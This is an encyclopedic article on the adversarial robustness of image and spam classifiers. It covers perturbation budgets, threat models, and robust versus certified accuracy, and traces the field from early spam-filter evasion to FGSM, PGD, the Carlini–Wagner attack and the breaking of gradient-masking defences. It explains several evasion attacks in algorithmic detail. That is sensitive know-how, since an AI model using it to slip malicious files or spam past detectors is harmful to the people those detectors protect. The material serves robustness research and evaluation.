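# Adversarial robustness of classifiers to small input perturbations

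## What it means for a classifier to be robust to small perturbations

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by the object they show or emails into spam and ordinary mail. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when someone makes a small change to its input. Modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers set by training on labelled examples. Without special training, they mostly lack adversarial robustness. Someone who knows the network can usually turn a correct label into a wrong one with a change too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have worked on the problem intensively since 2013. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) put the number of papers at more than 3,000 in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of image classifiers by robustness.

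Robustness matters for security because the writer of a malicious program gains by getting it past a malware detector. It also matters when there is no attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a capable person who is trying to make a system fail cannot do it, unplanned noise probably won't either.

### Scores, labels and margins

A classifier takes a list of numbers, x, as its input. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. The classifier is a function f that turns this list into one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. If a photograph of a cat scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and less for every other class, the label is "cat".

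The margin, here 0.9, is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier labels the input correctly when the margin is positive and incorrectly when it is negative.

An input's robustness depends on both the size of its margin and how fast the margin can fall as the input moves. A large margin alone does not make an input safe, because multiplying every score by ten makes the margin ten times larger without changing the label of any input. Suppose an "image" has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a classifier with two classes has a margin of 3x₁ − 2x₂. At x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5 the margin is 0.8. Lowering the first pixel by t and raising the second by t cuts the margin by 5t, the most that any change of at most t per pixel can, so the margin reaches zero at t = 0.16. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives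 the general rule for linear classifiers with two classes. When the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the smallest change per coordinate that brings the margin to zero is the size of the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights (here 0.8 / 5). Deep networks have no such simple formula, which accounts for much of the subject's difficulty.

### The budget and the attacker

A perturbation δ is a change added to an input. A norm measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed.

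The most common choice for CIFAR-10 is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) also uses it. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range.

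Under an ℓ2 budget, by contrast, a larger change in one place leaves less for the rest of the image. RobustBench sets this budget at 0.5 for the same images. An attacker could use all of it to move a single colour value across half its range, or spread it evenly and move every value by a little over two steps. A robustness score is therefore close to meaningless unless it is reported with its norm and budget.

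An adversarial example is an input x + δ, with δ inside the budget, that the classifier labels incorrectly. This definition assumes that adding δ doesn't change the correct label, and benchmark designers choose budgets small enough for that to hold. No one expects real attackers to keep every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. Carlini and colleagues call such norm limits a highly restricted model of real threats, but defend them because they are precise enough for an experiment to refute a claim of robustness, and because a classifier that fails within them will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Failing a test under these limits is therefore much more informative than passing it.

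The perturbation budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change and by how much, what the attacker knows and can react to, and whether the goal is any wrong label or a particular one. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole network, including every trained parameter, and can calculate which way to change each pixel. In the black-box setting, the attacker cannot look inside the network. Some black-box attackers can submit inputs and see the scores, others see only the final label, and others have the training data but no access to the network.

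Researchers usually judge a defence by assuming the attacker has white-box access, even though real attackers often have less. Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure when its design becomes public, and Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule here. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box attacker under the same budget, but not the reverse. Stopping only existing attacks is weak evidence of robustness, so they also want defences tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

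### Random noise, worst case and distance

Even with a fixed norm and budget, one can measure three different things, and the same network can do very well on one and very badly on another.

One way to measure robustness is to draw perturbations at random from within the budget and count how often the label stays right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this probabilistic robustness and built the benchmark *PRBench* around it. Another measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in the budget. The budget always includes a perturbation of zero, so an input that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier gets right. A third measure, which needs no budget, is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes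 the label. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) describes this geometrically as the distance from the input to the decision boundary, the surface on which the two highest scores tie.

Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, compared the effects of random and adversarially chosen noise on CIFAR-10, using the ℓ∞ norm and ε = 8/255 for both. They drew 100 random perturbations per image and found the adversarial ones with a standard attack that follows the network's gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest.

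| How they trained the network | Clean | Random noise | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% |
| Training for reliability under random noise | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% |
| Adversarial training | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% |

Random noise lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by three percentage points, while noise of the same permitted size chosen to cause errors lowers it by ninety-three. The gap is large because random noise rarely changes the pixels in a harmful combination. The second network loses almost no accuracy to random noise but does slightly worse than the ordinary one under attack. Only adversarial training, which trains the model on perturbed inputs recomputed against its current version at each step, substantially improves the result in the last column, and it lowers clean accuracy by ten percentage points.

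More random samples would not close the gap between the two tests. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a single failure. Whether such a rare failure matters depends on the use. Zhang and colleagues argue that many applications need only keep the risk below some acceptable level, and that seems right for a camera with a noisy sensor and no attacker. A low failure rate is not enough when an attacker can search for the one case in a billion.

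Distance to the decision boundary gives more information than robust accuracy at a single budget. Suppose a classifier labels four images correctly, and the smallest perturbations that change its labels have ℓ∞ sizes of 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 20/255. Its robust accuracy on those images is 75% at a budget of 4/255 and 50% at 8/255, and the same distances determine it at any other budget. Benchmarks mostly report robust accuracy at one agreed budget, which makes comparison easier but doesn't show how narrowly each image passed or failed.

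### Why robust accuracy comes as a range

To find the exact robust accuracy, one would have to rule out every perturbation for every input. Even if colour values could change only in whole steps, a budget of 8/255 would leave 17 settings for each of 3,072 values, and the number of combinations has nearly 3,800 digits. Some methods avoid enumeration, but Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. In practice, people compute upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy.

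Attacks test robustness by searching for a perturbation that changes the classifier's label to a wrong one. The usual kind starts at the image, calculates which small step would most increase the classifier's error, takes that step, trims the result to stay within the perturbation limit, and repeats. Finding a wrong label proves that the classifier is not robust at that input. An attack can also miss harmful perturbations, and a badly chosen step size or too few repetitions can make a weak classifier look strong. The share of inputs that survive an attack is therefore an upper estimate of robust accuracy, and evaluators now run standard suites of several attacks to lower it as far as they can.

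A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the margin stays positive for every perturbation in the budget. The simplest method replaces each pixel value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε, and each layer of the network then computes new intervals that contain every value that could occur. If the lowest possible score of the correct class ends up above the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation in the budget can change the label. But the intervals also contain combinations of values that no actual image could produce, so a robust input may fail the check. Exact verifiers avoid this problem, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so they often run out of time on large networks. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no perturbation in the budget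 changes the label. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy because a verifier may fail to certify a robust input.

A batch of ten images makes the arithmetic concrete. The classifier labels nine correctly, so clean accuracy is 90%. An attack breaks four of the nine and leaves five standing. A verifier proves three of those five safe. Nobody knows about the other two: the attack failed on them and so did the proof. Robust accuracy on this batch therefore lies between 30% and 50%. A better attack might lower the top of the range and a better verifier might raise the bottom, and if either one settles both remaining images, the range closes to a single number. (It would still be a number about ten images. How well they represent all the others is an ordinary sampling question, and neither attacks nor proofs help with it.)

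For real networks, the range between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, which contains the true robust accuracy, can be very narrow or too wide to be of much use. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compared two networks of identical design on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained the first adversarially, and it had 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% accuracy under a standard attack suite. Their verifier could not prove any of the first ten images safe within its 1,000-second limit, and they recorded the network's certified accuracy as roughly zero. They trained the second network so that interval bounds on it would stay tight. Its clean accuracy was 53.69%, about 20 points lower than the first network's, but its accuracy was 36.69% under attack and 35.84% certified, which places its robust accuracy within a range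 of less than one percentage point.

The first network may still have some robustness. Croce and colleagues consider attack estimates typically much closer to the truth than certified ones, especially for networks trained without a verifier in mind. If they are right, the first network is probably the more robust of the two, but no one has proved it. The same uncertainty arises for text, where the results in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) show only that the robust accuracy of one ordinarily trained classifier is between 0% and about 50%.

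### Fixed batches and closed loops

All of these measurements use fixed-batch evaluation, in which the tester chooses a set of inputs in advance and the system's outputs cannot change it. The standard case is a folder of photographs, where the label the classifier gives to one photograph does not change the next. The tester can shuffle the folder or split it between two machines and get the same score.

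In a car that steers by camera, by contrast, each output affects the inputs that follow. The car's software follows a policy, a rule that maps an observation to an action. The policy receives a frame and turns the wheel, the car moves, and the next frame shows the road from the car's new position. Closed-loop evaluation tests a policy under these conditions, and one run from start to finish is a rollout. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a policy drives a simulated car at 20 decisions a second, or 72,000 an hour, each based on a view that earlier decisions helped to produce. The author reports hours of driving on otherwise empty roads without a collision, but kept no log of routes or infractions, so this is an observation rather than a measurement.

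Standard learning theory assumes that examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explained in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this assumption fails when future observations depend on past predictions.

In what driving researchers call open-loop testing, a policy sees frames from a recorded real drive and reports what it would have done at each moment. Its answers do not affect the frames that follow. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, explains that open-loop tests cover situations the expert driver got into, while closed-loop tests cover those the policy gets itself into. Some open-loop tests can look closed-loop. In the first version of NAVSIM, a popular driving benchmark, the policy plans once from recorded frames, and a simulator plays the plan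 forward for a few seconds while the other traffic does not react. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the benchmark as open-loop because the policy gets no feedback.

A perturbation budget for the car has to specify more, since an attacker might alter one frame or every frame, and might wait for the worst moment. The relevant harm is a collision or a missed turn rather than a wrong label. A single misread frame could be harmless, because another arrives a twentieth of a second later, or it could put the car somewhere that no photograph in the folder resembles. Nearly all robustness scores published since 2013 come from fixed batches, so they may not predict how a system will behave once its outputs affect its inputs.

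## 2004 to 2015: the discovery that tiny changes flip predictions

Research on inputs designed to fool classifiers began with spam. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates its start to 2004. That year, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows exactly how the filter works. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier. It gives each word a weight according to how much more often it occurs in spam than in ordinary mail, adds up the weights for an email, and blocks the email if the total reaches a threshold. The spammer's best move is to add the words with the lowest weights until the total drops below the threshold. In the paper's test on 481 spam emails, the filter missed 94 as originally written, and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each.

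A second filter, designed with this strategy in mind, missed only 93. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides adapt in turn, this filter continued to outperform the plain one, but neither side's strategy stabilized. Words that looked innocent in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later they looked innocent again.

The choice of words added to spam mattered much more than their number. Lowd and Meek studied this attack in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They found that adding random or merely common words did not get spam past a naive Bayes filter, according to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006).

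Naive Bayes is linear because it adds up a fixed weight for each word, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. Biggio and Roli recall that as late as 2013, the designers of a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files reported that their most aggressive attack succeeded with only 0.025% of the files. Biggio and Roli think the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple to fool this one.

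The same year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented an attack that worked on both kinds, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (posted online in 2017). The attack lowers the classifier's "malicious" score by following its gradient in small steps, staying within a set distance of the original file, until the score stops falling. Their detectors counted about 100 keywords in each PDF, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a file past a linear detector.

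Neural networks at first looked much more robust, but only because their scores were nearly flat around many malicious files, so the attack had no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones, the attack worked on the networks too. An attacker who couldn't see inside the detector could train a substitute on 100 files labelled by the detector, attack the substitute, and evade the real one almost as often.

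### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made the problem famous with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), though they had set out to understand what image networks learn. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a different class. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected this change to visibly alter the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible.

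They posed the search as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, find the perturbation δ with the smallest ℓ2 norm such that the network gives x + δ the label l and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, so they replaced the requirement on the label with a penalty and minimised

c · |δ| + loss(x + δ, l),

where the loss is small when the network is confident in l. The constant c sets the price of a large change. If c is too high, the best δ is close to zero and the label doesn't change. If c is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the outer loop as a line search for the c that gives the closest adversarial example. For each c, Szegedy and colleagues ran L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that uses the gradients from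 recent steps to estimate how a function curves. The result is only an approximation, and the true smallest perturbation may be smaller still.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported attacks on small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 grey pixels, on AlexNet, trained on ImageNet photographs, and on a network with about a billion parameters trained on some ten million YouTube images. The attacks found an adversarial example for every image tried. For AlexNet, the average perturbation over 64 images had a root-mean-square size of 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The digits needed larger perturbations, about 0.06, or 15 steps, for networks with two hidden layers. Gaussian noise some sixteen times as large made the digits hard for a person to read, but the networks still classified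 about half of them correctly.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that a perturbation made for one network could fool another. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They then perturbed test images to fool the networks trained on the first half, and used these images to test a network trained on the second half. That network misclassified 2.1% of the unmodified test images. The table gives its error rates.

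| Change to the test images | Size about 0.06 | Enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Made for a network of the same design | 5.9% | 43% |
| Made for a network of a different design | 5.1% | 22% |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Most of the perturbations did not transfer at their original size, which is unsurprising because each was only just large enough to fool the network it was made for. The enlarged ones are stronger evidence of transfer, because the two networks had no training image in common and noise of the same size had almost no effect. Transfer also makes secrecy a poor defence, because an attacker can practise on a different network, as Biggio and colleagues had already done with their PDF detectors.

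Szegedy and colleagues were unsure why a network that does well on new images should fail on near-copies of them. They suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers among the reals, so rare that a test set almost never contains one but so densely spread that there is one near every image. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change. The limits for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them gives a limit of about 790,000 for the whole network. They noted that such a large limit does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would have ruled them out.

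### Small effects that add up

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. People had mostly blamed extreme nonlinearity.

In a two-class linear classifier, if each pixel can change by at most ε (an ℓ∞ budget), the most harmful perturbation lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For n pixels with an average absolute weight of m, the reduction is εmn, which grows in proportion to n even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

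A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If all the weights have the same size, m, the chosen perturbation moves the margin by 3,072εm. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change instead, most of the contributions cancel, and their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of εm√3,072, or about 55εm. The chosen perturbation therefore moves the margin about 55 times as far as random signs typically do, although both change every value by ε.

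If the margin is 10m, for example, the chosen perturbation brings it to zero by changing each value by less than one step in 255. A perturbation with random signs would typically need changes of 46 steps, and half of all random patterns would raise the margin. Fewer than one random pattern in 50 million has at least a tenth of the effect of the chosen one. This is consistent with the wide gap between random and adversarial noise that Robey and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

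The factor of 55 depends on the weights being equal. If one pixel carried nearly all the weight, random signs would move the score about as far as chosen ones. *Robustness of classifiers* gives a result for the ℓ2 norm that holds for any weights. Only the part of a perturbation that points straight at the decision boundary brings the input closer to it. In d dimensions, a random direction typically has about 1/√d of its length along any given line. To change the label, random noise must therefore be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation. The proof covers linear classifiers and nonlinear ones whose decision boundaries curve only slightly. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, later extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including noise bounded in the ℓ∞ norm.

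The experiments in *Robustness of classifiers* tested a case between random and chosen noise, in which the attacker looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label using only k randomly selected independent directions. The theory predicts that this perturbation will be √(d/k) times as long as the shortest one overall. On four networks, with k as small as a hundredth of d, the average length was within about 10% of the prediction. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the directions thus needs a perturbation only about ten times as long, which may still be hard to see. The experiments did not measure purely random noise, for which the √d rule is supported by the proof and by plots in which the boundaries look nearly flat.

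### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave almost linearly because designers build them from nearly linear components, which are easier to train. If that is right, the best attack on a linear approximation of a network should also work on the network itself.

Let J(x) be the loss, which measures how badly the network does on image x with its correct label, and let g be the gradient of J with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation,

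J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g·δ.

The last term is a sum of products gᵢδᵢ, one for each pixel value. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each product is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. The perturbation that most increases the approximate loss is therefore

δ = ε · sign(g).

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient, which backpropagation can compute, whereas L-BFGS needs many. For a linear classifier with two classes, it finds the exact worst-case perturbation.

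On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the method gave a linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15% wrong. (That ε applies to rescaled pixel values, so it isn't comparable with 8/255.) These perturbations are not tiny, since 0.25 on MNIST is a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defended that size by arguing that the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them easily. They also showed an ImageNet photograph that a network misclassified at ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest step an image file can record.

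The linear account also suggested why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the direction of a perturbation matters more than its exact end point, and networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, then a direction that fools one network will often fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with adversarial examples made for a maxout network. When a linear classifier also got one wrong, it chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is much less linear because it responds strongly only to inputs near a stored pattern. They concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant part of transfer, though not all of it.

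Other researchers questioned the linear explanation. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, attributed the problem to classifiers that are not flexible enough for the difficulty of their task, a view that fits fairly well with the linear one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports stronger evidence against the linear explanation. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and the paper found that the path from an image to its fast-gradient adversarial example crosses many of them, typically more than a path in a random direction does. That rules out the literal claim that a network is linear around each image. A looser version could still hold if the slope changes little from one piece to the next, a question that later explanations addressed.

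### The first cheap adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small network. This reduced its error on clean digits, but generating the examples with L-BFGS was too slow to be practical. With the fast gradient sign method, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples against the current network at every training step. They minimised the average of the losses on the original image and its perturbed copy.

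Adversarial training cut the maxout network's error rate on fast-gradient examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on clean digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84% in the original network, and averaged 0.78% in a larger one. Networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the fast-gradient examples, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel. Averaging twelve networks didn't help much either, with an error rate of 91.1%.

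By 2015, researchers had a simple explanation for the weakness and a defence, adversarial training, that took little compute and seemed to remove most of the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues described it as only a partial correction, and noted that the trained network was still 81.4% confident on average when an adversarial example fooled it. They suspected that the properties that make networks easy to train also make them easy to fool. They had tried less linear designs, but every one that resisted attack did poorly even on its training data. They hoped that better optimisation methods would eventually make such networks trainable.

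The 17.9% error rate also came from the same one-step attack used in training, so it was weak evidence of how well the network would resist an attacker who takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Researchers soon began using such attacks.

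## 2016 to 2018: stronger attacks, adversarial training and broken defences

In 2016 a defence called defensive distillation, which requires training the network a second time, cut the success rate of the known attacks from 95% to 0.5% and seemed to have nearly solved the problem. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then showed, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, that distillation had stopped those attacks from working without making the network much harder to fool.

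### Defensive distillation and the Carlini–Wagner attack

Distillation changes the last step of the network, the softmax, which turns the class scores z into probabilities. With a "temperature" T, the probability of class i is

exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The defender trains one network at a high temperature, such as T = 100, and uses it to assign probabilities to every training image. A second network of the same design learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, but runs at T = 1 after training. Because training divided its scores by 100, the second network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute scores for each image and found an average of 482, against 5.8 for an ordinary network.

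Multiplying every score by 100 turns a lead of 5 for the top class into a lead of 500. The probability of the runner-up falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer working with 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The gradient of the loss also rounds to zero, so the L-BFGS attack has no direction to follow and stops where it started. But the multiplication changes no label, so the adversarial examples can still exist.

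The Carlini–Wagner attack works on the scores directly. For a chosen wrong class t, it uses the function

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ ),

which measures how far the strongest other class is ahead of t. For a photograph that scores 4.1 for "cat" and 3.2 for "dog", f starts at 0.9 when the target is "dog". With κ = 0, it reaches zero when "dog" draws level. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ, which gives examples that transfer better to other networks. The attack minimises

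|δ|² + c · f(x + δ).

Every pixel must also stay between 0 and 1. If the attack clips pixels at those limits, the gradient for a clipped pixel is zero and the search can get stuck. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and searched over w without limits.

As in the L-BFGS attack, c balances the two aims, but here it multiplies the label term, so a value that is too large makes the perturbation bigger than necessary. The attack uses binary search to find the smallest c that works. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, and the usual training loss, which earlier attacks had used, performed worst. Its gradient was about half a million times smaller at the original image than at the adversarial example, so a c large enough to move the optimiser away from the original image was far too large near the adversarial example.

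On distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack produced the chosen wrong label every time. Distillation made the attacker's job slightly harder, raising the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation for randomly chosen targets from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Even the older L-BFGS attack worked again if the attacker divided the scores by the distillation temperature T before the softmax. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the same change, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

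### Projected gradient descent and the min–max problem

Researchers often tested adversarially trained models with the same one-step attack they had used in training, which made the tests unreliable. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) instead used projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack, for both training and testing.

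PGD starts from a random perturbation inside the budget. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss J at the perturbed image, moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and then brings any value that has moved more than ε back to the limit (the projection):

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇J(x + δ)), −ε, ε ).

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. A colour value of 100 might start at 105, move to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value comes down again, which cannot happen in the one-step method. Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection instead shortens the whole perturbation to length ε. An attacker can repeat the run from several random starts and keep the most harmful result.

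They described attack and defence as two halves of one optimisation problem. With θ for the network's parameters and L for the loss, the trainer looks for

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images x with labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the trainer's. If the inner maximum is small for every image, no perturbation in the budget does much damage, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

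To solve the outer problem, the trainer needs to know how the worst-case loss responds to a change in θ. Changing θ also changes which perturbation is worst, but Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that the trainer can ignore this effect when there is a single worst perturbation and the loss is smooth. For example, if the loss is θδ − δ²/2, the worst δ equals θ, so the worst-case loss is θ²/2, with slope θ. Holding δ fixed at its worst value and differentiating the loss with respect to θ gives a slope of δ, which is also θ. In practice, the trainer therefore runs PGD on a batch of images and updates the network as if the perturbed images were ordinary training data.

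Real networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions. Their loss has kinks, and PGD finds local maxima, which may not be the worst perturbations. Two perturbations can also tie for worst, in which case an update that lowers the loss at one may raise it at the other. Mądry and colleagues claim in an appendix that the update still lowers the worst-case loss, but their proof shows only that the opposite update raises it, which is not enough when there are ties. The better evidence is that, in their experiments, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily throughout training.

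Madry et al. (2017) tested whether projected gradient descent (PGD) comes close to finding the worst-case perturbation. They ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each image, the end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that a rare and much worse perturbation could still exist.

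The table gives the accuracy of their larger CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255.

| Training images | Clean | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step adversarial examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The middle row shows that testing a network with the attack used to train it can be very misleading. That network got every image wrong against PGD, but it did better on images altered by the one-step attack than on clean ones, because the one-step attack produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise them.

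On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the PGD-trained network had 98.8% accuracy on clean images, 93.2% against one 40-step run of PGD, and 89.3% against 100-step PGD from 20 random starts. It did well partly because the digits are almost pure black and white. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each of which set pixels below some brightness to zero and so erased small changes to dark pixels. When they built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

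No such shortcut exists for photographs like those in CIFAR-10, and Mądry and colleagues called their result on that dataset "still far from satisfactory". They also found that a network must be larger to classify perturbed images reliably than to classify unperturbed ones. Their smallest MNIST networks could learn the digits with ordinary training, but gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

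### Masked gradients

Distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attackers without proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

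Several of the seven defences cleaned up the image before classifying it, for example by JPEG compression or by reducing the number of colour levels. Such a classifier computes f(g(x)), where g does the cleaning and f is an ordinary network. If g rounds pixel values to the nearest tenth, 0.43 and 0.431 both become 0.4. The slope of g is zero there, so the gradient of the whole classifier is zero too. Over a wider range, though, the output of g rises as fast as its input, because a cleaned image has to look like the original. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran the real defence when computing the label, but treated g as if it returned its input unchanged when computing the gradient. They called this method backward pass differentiable approximation. The approximation makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps.

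If a defence includes a step whose output is not close to its input, the attacker can compute gradients using a smooth function with a similar shape. Thermometer encoding, for example, turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced the sudden jumps in this encoding with ramps when computing gradients. Combined with adversarial training, thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. The new attack cut this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. The designers had used a weak attack in training, and the network had not learned to resist stronger ones.

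Other defences relied on randomness. One resized each image by a random amount and padded it with a random border before classifying it. A gradient computed for one draw is right only for that draw, and the next draw may undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws,

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇J(tᵢ(x + δ)),

where each tᵢ is one random transformation. The average points towards a perturbation that works for most draws. The designers had reported 32.8% accuracy against their strongest attack and had dismissed an attack over more random choices as "computationally impossible". With averaging, accuracy fell to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

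The partly broken defence, Defense-GAN, replaced each digit with the closest one that a generative model could produce. The attack succeeded on 45% of images. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' PGD training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the original figure, and a variant kept 15% against perturbations about half as large.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of masked gradients that designers of defences can check for. One sign is that a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, or that an attack without access to the network beats one with full access. Another is that random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Attacks should also succeed more often when larger perturbations are allowed, and should always succeed when there is no limit, since an attacker could turn every image into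 the same grey square.

These checks still catch problems. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained by guessing labels and receiving a reward for correct guesses. It kept 48.84% accuracy on PGD examples made with its own gradients, but only 8.29% on examples made for an ordinary network of the same design. Its gradients pointed in inconsistent directions at successive PGD steps, so the attack made little progress. Under a stronger gradient attack, its accuracy was 16.71%, only slightly above the ordinary network's 15.42%. Zou and colleagues conclude that this kind of training disrupts the search for adversarial examples without removing them.

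### Attacks without gradients

Black-box attacks are useful for testing defences even when the tester has the whole network, because they don't rely on the network's own gradients, which can be misleading. If the network returns its scores, the attacker can estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and seeing how the scores change. Square Attack works without estimating gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of the image, within an ℓ∞ budget, and keeps a change only if the scores move towards an error. In tests by Zou and colleagues, it reduced the reward-trained classifier's accuracy to 11.96% and the ordinary one's to 11.6%, which is further evidence that the apparent robustness came from gradient masking.

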